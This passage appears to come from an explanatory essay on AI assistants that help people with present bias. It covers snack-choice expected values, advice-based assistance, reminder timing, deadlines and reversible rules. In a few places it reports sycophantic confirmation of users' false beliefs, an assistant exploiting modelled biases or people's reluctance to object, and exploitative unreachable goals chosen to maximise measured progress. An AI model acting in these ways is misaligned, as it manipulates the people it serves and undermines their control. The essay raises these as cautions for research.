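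The ratings and the regrets come from separate analyses, so they don't show that the same people approved first and were sorry later. The researchers also examined each conversation alone, so they would have missed anyone who later regretted a message but didn't say so in the same chat. Most of what they measured was the potential for harm, as judged by a program, rather than actual harm.

The three risks probably have different causes. Somebody whose false beliefs Claude confirms doesn't know the consequences, much like the customer with the wrong television. Somebody who sends a scripted message may be choosing what is easy now over what is better for them later, which looks more like present bias. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. In that case, the people who approved might still approve after thinking it over.

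An experiment could separate these explanations by letting people choose between a frank assistant and an agreeable one, once in advance and again during a difficult conversation. None of the studies above included this test.

| Choice in advance | Choice during the conversation | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | Agreeable | Present bias |
| Agreeable, but frank after seeing how the advice turned out for others | Follows the latest choice | Not knowing the consequences |
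| Agreeable, even after seeing that | Agreeable | A considered wish for agreement |

A single switch from frank to agreeable wouldn't settle the matter for any particular person, for the reason Strack and Taubinsky gave about snacks. Somebody might rightly want frankness on most days and comfort on the day their father dies.

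## Choosing help when the agent's goals and biases are uncertain

An assistant usually has to act before anyone can run an experiment like that. Suppose an assistant brings a daily snack to someone who eats a donut whenever one is in front of them. This person may be a donut lover, for whom a donut is worth 1 and kale 0, or the tempted dieter with ψ = 3, for whom a donut is worth −1 and kale 1. Both eat the donut, so seeing the person eat more donuts wouldn't help the assistant tell which of the two it is helping. It has only a probability, x, that the person is the dieter.

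The assistant can bring a donut, bring only kale, or ask the day before. Asking carries a penalty c for the interruption and the bother of answering. The table measures the person's good by system 2's reward, which is only one possible standard.

| What the assistant does | Donut lover | Tempted dieter | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings a donut | 1 | −1 | 1 − 2x |
| Brings only kale | 0 | 1 | x |
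| Asks a day ahead and brings what the person orders | 1 − c | 1 − c | 1 − c |

If the assistant doesn't ask, it should bring the donut when x is below 1/3 and kale when x is above it. The threshold is lower than 1/2 because the wrong snack reduces the dieter's utility by 2 and the donut lover's by only 1. At x = 0.4 the person is probably a donut lover, but kale is still the better guess because its expected utility is 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the donut. Asking is better than either guess at this x if c is below 0.6.

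Asking is worthwhile if c is below both 2x and 1 − x. It is most valuable at x = 1/3, where the two snacks look equally good, and has little value at x = 0.02. Rational-actor inference amounts to setting x to 0, so an assistant that relies on it assigns no value to asking and brings the dieter the wrong snack.

### Which advance answers to trust

The calculation assumes that the order always reveals whether the person is a dieter or a donut lover. A day's notice is enough for the dieter with ψ = 3, but a dieter with ψ = 4 would need two days. Some donut lovers may also order kale because it sounds better. If 80% of dieters and 10% of donut lovers order kale, following the order is worth 0.78 at x = 0.4, and asking is worthwhile only if c is below 0.38.

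The wording of the question also matters. A person asked "What shall I bring you tomorrow?" makes a decision and gets what they choose, whereas "Will you leave the donut alone tomorrow?" only elicits a forecast, and a naive dieter will sincerely say yes. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025), which presents an assistant built on intentions that users state in advance, cites a study of such forecasts, in which people gradually weakened the restrictions they had set themselves but expected to strengthen them again very soon.

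A person's answer about what they want can also go out of date. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) distinguish a person who joins a gym and then breaks a leg from one who stops going although nothing has changed. The earlier answer deserves priority over the later one only in the second kind of case. An assistant can check for the first kind by asking what has changed, although a tempted person may find some change to use as an excuse.

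Even a calm, timely answer may leave out goals that matter to the person. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people often failed to list objectives that they later recognised as important. It suggests that an assistant should propose candidate goals for the person to edit and endorse. It also cites a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on equally relevant and better-worded goals from an AI. For the dieter, asking "You've mentioned your diet; does that apply to snacks?" may therefore be better than announcing that snacks will now be healthy.

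### Suggestions that also work as questions

An assistant can learn without asking anything outright if it makes suggestions and watches which ones the agent takes. This is the approach of *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, by De Peuter and Kaski. Their simulated agent first picks the best action a that it can think of, with some softmax noise. It then considers the suggestion a′ and switches to it with probability

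P(a → a′) = exp(α₂[Q̂(a′) − Q̂(a)]) / (1 + exp(α₂[Q̂(a′) − Q̂(a)]))

Here Q̂ is the agent's own estimate of an action's value, which its biases may distort, and α₂ is the precision of this second choice. At α₂ = 2, the agent has an 88% chance of accepting a suggestion that seems 1 unit better and a 12% chance of accepting one that seems 1 unit worse.

A refusal can mean that the agent dislikes the suggestion or that a bias stopped the agent from considering it, so the assistant updates its beliefs about the agent's goals and biases together. One bias in the simulations is *anchoring*, which makes people resist large changes to a plan. Agents with this bias refuse to add any stop more than 500 metres from their current route.

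Suppose that a tourist is equally likely to like museums or not, and equally likely to be anchored or not. Tourists who like museums accept a nearby one 90% of the time, and the others accept it 10% of the time. Unanchored tourists respond to distant museums in the same way, while anchored ones always refuse them. If the tourist turns down a distant museum and then accepts a nearby one, the probability that they like museums rises to 84%, and the probability that they are anchored rises to 85%. For an assistant whose model left out anchoring, the two responses would cancel out, and the probability that the tourist likes museums would return to 50%.

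To choose its next suggestion, the assistant uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that estimates the value of actions by simulating many possible futures:

1. It draws one reward function and one set of biases at random, according to its current beliefs.
2. It simulates several rounds of suggestions to an agent with those settings, along with the agent's responses.
3. It scores the suggestions on that path by the reward the simulated agent received.
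4. After many such draws, it makes the suggestion with the best average score, watches the real response and updates its beliefs.

Different kinds of agent respond differently in the simulations, so the search scores a suggestion higher if it will help the assistant choose better ones later. The assistant therefore needs no separate rule for when to gather information.

De Peuter and Kaski compared this adviser with assistants that act in the agent's place. In one task, the agent planned a day trip by choosing from 100 places, weighing its interests in 20 topics against admission prices. About half of the 75 simulated agents had an anchoring bias. The adviser led to better trips than any rival once the agent had made 18 decisions, and a hybrid that could also change the plan itself did so after 8 decisions.

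The other task was to decide how much of three products to make each day when demand is uncertain. These agents could be too optimistic or too pessimistic about sales. The table shows the total reward over 50 days, averaged across 20 runs.

| Who decides | Reward |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 123.7 |
| Assistant, with control sometimes returned to the agent | 163.1 |
| Assistant, after watching the agent for 10 days | 165.6 |
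| Agent with advice, or the assistant directly | 175.0 |
| Agent with advice | 185.5 |
| Assistant that knows the true reward function | 187.6 |

Advice alone came close to perfect automation, but the agent had to make all 50 decisions. When the agent made only a few, it was better to let the assistant make every decision based on its initial assumptions.

Better inference explains only a small part of the adviser's lead over automation. De Peuter and Kaski give more weight to the agent's ability to ignore a bad suggestion, whereas a bad automatic change takes effect. But a tempted agent can reject good suggestions and accept bad ones. Under the acceptance rule with α₂ = 2, a dieter with ψ = 3 who has picked a donut would accept a suggestion to switch to kale 12% of the time on the day, 59% the day before and 93% three days before. On the day, the dieter would usually accept a suggestion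 to have a donut. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that some biases make agents follow bad advice, and say that an assistant can allow for this if its model includes those biases. They did not test present bias. They also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of a person's biases could exploit them to weaken that person's control.

### A car that avoids the donut shop

*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) models a time-inconsistent person on a map adapted from Evans and colleagues' lunch example. Somebody who wants to eat healthily asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant. At each step the car proposes a move, and the person either allows it or makes the effort to override it. They override when their own best move seems enough better to justify the effort, optimistically assuming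 that the car will do what they want from the next step on.

The car is given the person's ranking of the restaurants, but it has to infer how steeply they discount and how much effort an override takes from what they allow. For a person who discounts steeply (k of 2 or more), the result depends on how much effort an override takes.

| Cost of overriding | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | The person takes the wheel near the donut shop and stops there |
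| Between 0.2 and 0.4 | The person accepts a detour that avoids the shop |
| 0.4 or more | The car can drive straight past the shop |

In the middle row, the car tries the direct route on early trips, but the person overrides it at the shop. On later trips, the car uses the foresight that Alice lacked on her walk to lunch and takes the detour, which adds two steps. A naive person sees no need for the detour, but doesn't mind it enough to take the wheel.

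The method never closes off an option, which Çelikok and colleagues regard as a requirement for any assistant of this kind. But its success depends on the person's reluctance to object, which makes the last row uncomfortable. A person who wants a donut but goes without because taking the wheel is too much trouble hasn't agreed to skip it. Since the car takes the goal as given, it would treat a donut lover the same way, and would learn how long a detour they will put up with.

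In another of their simulations, the person is right about the environment and the assistant is wrong. The assistant learns from the person's overrides and ends up doing about as well as the person would alone. An override can therefore be a lapse by the person or a correction of the assistant's mistake, and designers who assume they know the person's goal are also assuming which of the two it is.

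### Reminders for people who lose sight of a goal

Some assistants try to make the person more farsighted instead of suggesting or taking actions. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that reminds a patient that physiotherapy will get them back to their favourite sport. In their model, a reminder lowers the person's discount rate k for one step. The app has to predict when the person would settle for a nearby distraction, such as television, without a reminder. Moore and colleagues consider a missed reminder worse than an unnecessary one, because missing a reminder can keep the person from reaching the goal, while an unnecessary one only annoys them.

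Since planning with hyperbolic discounting takes so much computation, they ask whether an exponential model could time the reminders well enough. They propose the discount factor

γ_safe = 1/(1 + k)

Hyperbolic weights shrink by a factor of γ_safe at the first step and by a smaller proportion at each later step. An exponential agent with discount factor γ_safe discounts by that factor at every step, so it values a distant goal less than the person does. If even this agent would reach the goal unaided, the person will too, so the app can safely stay quiet.

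Economists more often use exp(−k), which comes from treating the discount rate as an average risk that the reward will disappear before it arrives. This is always smaller than γ_safe, so it also avoids missed reminders, but it leads to more unnecessary ones. Suppose k = 1, a distraction is available at the next step, and a goal worth 1 is two steps after that. The person values the goal at 0.33 and needs a reminder only if the distraction is worth more than that. With γ_safe, the app calculates the goal's value as 0.25, so it sends unnecessary reminders when the distraction is worth between 0.25 and 0.33. With exp(−k), it calculates 0.14, so it sends them when the distraction is worth between 0.14 and 0.33.

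The proof that the app never misses a needed reminder applies only when the app has the correct value of k, every action has only one possible result, the intermediate steps carry no penalty, and the person chooses without random error. The app must also treat a reminder as making people perfectly patient, so it will send reminders to people whom no real reminder could move.

Moore and colleagues relaxed most of these conditions in simulations with 1,000 randomly generated environments. The app now had to learn how actions lead from one state to another, and each simulated person discounted hyperbolically with a k between 0.1 and 5. The app that used γ_safe did better than one that modelled the person as a hyperbolic discounter with the correct k, and it needed a tiny fraction of the computing time.

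The hyperbolic model predicted people's valuations more accurately than the exponential model, but its remaining errors more often led the app to expect success when the person was about to give up. Once the app knew how the environment worked, the hyperbolic model matched the best possible policy. The exponential model's advantage therefore came from its pessimistic predictions while the app was still learning, not from describing people better.

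An app can be too pessimistic. One that sent a reminder at every step earned a low reward overall and had a false-positive rate of 0.8, compared with 0.075 for exp(−k) and an even lower rate for γ_safe. The right amount of pessimism also depends on the person and the goal. For people who were already farsighted, exp(−k) did slightly better than γ_safe. An app that learned the discount factor from behaviour did worse than γ_safe when the goal was near, but the gap closed as the goal got further away.

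These results don't support inferring what people want by assuming they are rational, because the app is given the person's goal and uses the exponential model only to time its reminders. If the patient had decided that an evening of television was worth more than a session of physiotherapy, preferring too many reminders to too few would no longer make sense. The model also leaves out preference reversals. Moore and colleagues say it is unclear whether an exponential model could be used to plan help that relies on them, such as encouraging people to commit in advance.

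### Deadlines and detours in a task

Besides sending reminders, a teacher or an app can change which steps of a task are available. Kleinberg and Oren represent a task as a graph whose nodes are stages of progress and whose edges are steps that take effort. At each stage, a naive agent compares the routes to the end, counting the effort of the next step in full and all later effort at β times its value. It takes the first step of the route that seems best, then compares again. It gives up if even the best route seems to take more effort than the reward is worth, with the reward also counted at β times its value.

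In their example, a student has three weeks to finish two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Completing the course is worth 16 to her, and her present-bias parameter β is 1/2.

| Week | Plan that looks best | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing now, then one project a week: 1 + 8/2 = 5 | Nothing |
| 2 | Nothing now, then both next week: 1 + 9/2 = 5.5 | Nothing |
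| 3 | Both now, for 9, but the reward counts as 8 | Drops the course |

The teacher can prevent this by requiring one project by the end of week two. The student then does one project in each of the last two weeks, at a total cost of 9 for a reward of 16.

The teacher doesn't need to know a student's β exactly. By the same calculation, the deadline keeps students with β between 1/3 and 0.56 from dropping out. It saves some effort for those between 0.56 and 0.6, who would otherwise finish but do both projects in the last week. It makes no difference to students above 0.6, or to those below 1/3, who drop out either way. But the deadline can hurt a student who is ill in week two, so uncertainty about her circumstances matters more here than uncertainty about her bias.

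Kleinberg and Oren prove two results that would help an assistant facing an unknown β. As β varies from 0 to 1, the number of different routes that agents take through the graph representing a task is never more than the number of edges, so the assistant has a limited list of behaviours to prepare for. They also show that any task in which the waste from present bias grows exponentially with the task's size must contain a large copy of one pattern, in which the agent can finish or put off the task at one stage after another. For example, if a job costs 1 today and 1.9 times as much with each day's delay, an agent with β = 1/2 always prefers to do it tomorrow, and after ten days it costs 613. A planner could look for this pattern before learning anything about the person.

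Removing options isn't always enough. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* describes an engineer, Bob, whose manager, Alice, wants him to test a product thoroughly. With β = 1/2, he sees these routes:

| Route | Costs of the steps | Cost as Bob sees it at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 10, 10, 10 | 20 |
| Simplified | 10, 8, 8 | 18 |
| Shortcut | 10, 2, 10 | 16 |

Bob counts the reward of 36 as 18. If Alice only removes the shortcut, he takes the simplified route, because the thorough one seems to cost more than it is worth. So she also adds a small step, costing 1, from the simplified route to the thorough one. Bob starts on the simplified route, then switches and tests thoroughly, because switching now seems to cost less than continuing (11 against 12).

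The trick works because Bob will change his mind, and it serves Alice's goal. His real costs are 31, compared with 22 for the shortcut, so her help reduces his gain from 14 to 5 unless thorough testing also matters to him. An assistant that used this method for Bob's own good would need to be sure which route he would endorse.

Finding the smallest set of changes that works is also hard. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* proves that the problem is NP-hard even for graphs that are nearly trees, meaning that no known method solves all cases quickly. It becomes manageable if the routes through such a graph also have few distinct total costs. Many everyday projects may meet both conditions.

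These calculations assume that β is known. *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) describes a model by Albers and Kraft in which present bias lies somewhere in a given set and may vary over time. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) is also about designing incentives, such as rewards, deadlines and penalty fees, for time-inconsistent people.

### Goals that people will finish, and goals they won't

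When a task requires steady progress, such as exercising for 30 hours in a month, a planner doesn't need to search through a graph. Akagi and Kurashima (2026), in *Delta Matters*, derive exact formulas for how a β–δ agent spreads out such work and when it gives up. In one version, the effort of a day's work, in the same units as the reward, is the square of the hours worked. Suppose someone with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 has two days to do six hours of work for a reward of 30. The reward counts as 15 because it arrives afterwards. On the first day they work two hours and plan four for the next. On the second day, the effort of those four hours is 16, which is more than 15, so they quit and get nothing. With a goal of 5.5 hours, the second day's effort would be 13.4, and they would finish.

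A slightly easier goal therefore gets 5.5 hours of work out of them instead of two. But Akagi and Kurashima find that, over longer periods, a planner can sometimes get the most work out of people by setting a goal they will never reach. They work hard, then give up and aren't paid. Akagi and Kurashima call these rewards exploitative and warn that repeated failure could damage people's confidence and their trust in whoever designs the incentives, and that the greatest losses would fall on those with the strongest present bias. An assistant that measured its success by progress alone would have a reason to use such rewards.

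Unreachable goals produce the most extra work when β is low and δ is high. The best way to divide a reward into instalments also depends strongly on δ within the range that field studies find (β of about 0.5 to 0.9 and δ of about 0.90 to 0.99). This is a problem for an assistant, because Abbring and colleagues found that samples of realistic size identify only the product βδ, not the two discount parameters separately.

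The best plan also depends on the discount function. A related model that Akagi and Kurashima published with Kim in 2025 uses continuous time and hyperbolic discounting. In that model, unreachable goals never increase progress, and dividing a reward as finely as possible is always best. People can give up halfway in both models, so an assistant that had seen only that behavior would have little basis for choosing between the two plans.

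### Rewards that arrive earlier

Another way to help somebody who looks only a step or two ahead is to include the value of the distant goal in the score for the next step. A team of psychologists and computer scientists tested this in four experiments published in 2019. They added points to each step equal to the change in the best total the person could still achieve. At the fork, where the left is worth 1 and the right 5, going left earns 1 but gives up a possible 5, for a score of −4. Going right gives up nothing and scores 0. Somebody who compared only these two scores would go right.

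In one experiment, participants flew a plane between cities, making a profit or loss on each flight, and the best route began with a loss. Without help, their median result was a loss of 18.75 points per round. With extra points built into the prices, it was a gain of 5 points. Extra points that only rewarded flights towards the most profitable city did not help significantly.

In another experiment, participants had a to-do list of five daunting writing assignments and a $20 bonus for finishing them all. Of those who got points calculated in this way, 85% finished, compared with 56% of those who got no points or the same number for every task. Most of the benefit came from getting people started, since 95% of everyone who finished one assignment also finished the rest. When a second project worth only $1 was added to the list, 11% of those with points calculated in this way spent time on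 it, compared with 33% of those without points and 42% of those whose points depended only on the length of each task.

The method guarantees that the points never make a bad plan optimal, even if the designer has misjudged how valuable each stage is, because the points along any route cancel out except for a constant. They are a form of potential shaping, which also makes it impossible to recover a unique reward function from behaviour. But the guarantee applies only to people who plan far ahead and discount exponentially, and the points are meant for people who don't. Someone who follows the points step by step will go wrong wherever the designer's estimates are wrong.

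The researchers knew those values because they had set the bonuses themselves, but an app can't look up how much finishing a novel is worth to its user. If an app doesn't know what its user wants, giving points for eating kale would help a dieter but mislead a donut lover.

### Overriding people or letting them err

All the forms of help above can be used too little or too much. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) observes that an assistant that intervenes too little may leave people unsupported, while one that intervenes too much may be intrusive or paternalistic, or make them dependent on it. It lists reversible actions and user-adjustable levels of initiative as areas that need research. The snack example shows how valuable reversibility can be. Suppose the assistant now has to set a rule for 30 days.

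| Rule | Donut lover | Tempted dieter | Expected value at x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donuts, with no changes | 30 | −30 | 6 |
| Kale, with no changes | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| Kale, with changes on the spot | 30 | −30 | 6 |
| Donuts, with changes from the next day | 30 | 28 | 29.2 |
| Kale, with changes from the next day | 29 | 30 | 29.4 |

If a change of snack takes effect the next day, it hardly matters which snack the assistant starts with. The donut lover asks for donuts from tomorrow, the dieter asks for kale or keeps it, and each gets the wrong snack for at most one day. Allowing immediate changes would not help the dieter, who would switch to donuts every day. The delay leaves the decision with the person and affects only when they make it.

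The calculation optimistically assumes that people bother to change the rule. If the donut lover never does, a kale rule gives them nothing for a month, and the assistant might mistake their silence for consent. The assistant could reduce this risk by asking again after a few days. A dieter with a larger ψ would also need a longer delay, and any delay would irritate a donut lover on their birthday.

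Delay is most useful when the person is about to do something irreversible and waiting does little harm, as when an assistant holds back an angry email for an hour. If the assistant itself is about to do something irreversible, such as cancelling a booking because it has inferred that the person is tired, it should ask first even if it is very likely to be right, because asking takes little time and a mistake can't be corrected later. Neither rule applies when delay would itself do harm, as in an emergency.

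The people who most need help are the least likely to consent to it. A naive person in the self-driving car would probably call the detour a waste of time, because they expect to resist the donut. The car could take the detour anyway and count on them not to object. It could also tell them before leaving that they stopped for a donut on four of the last five trips, and ask which route they prefer. This may make them more sophisticated. If they still turn down the detour, they at least do so knowing their record.

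*When Should an AI Act?* (2026) proposes that people should always be able to defer, reject or modify what an assistant suggests, and that the assistant should vary the strength of its help instead of switching it on or off. The dieter will sometimes use this power to refuse the kale, but it also gives the assistant its best chance of finding out that it is wrong. If the assistant always serves kale and allows no changes, a donut lover and a dieter both eat kale every day, so its estimate of x stays at 0.4.
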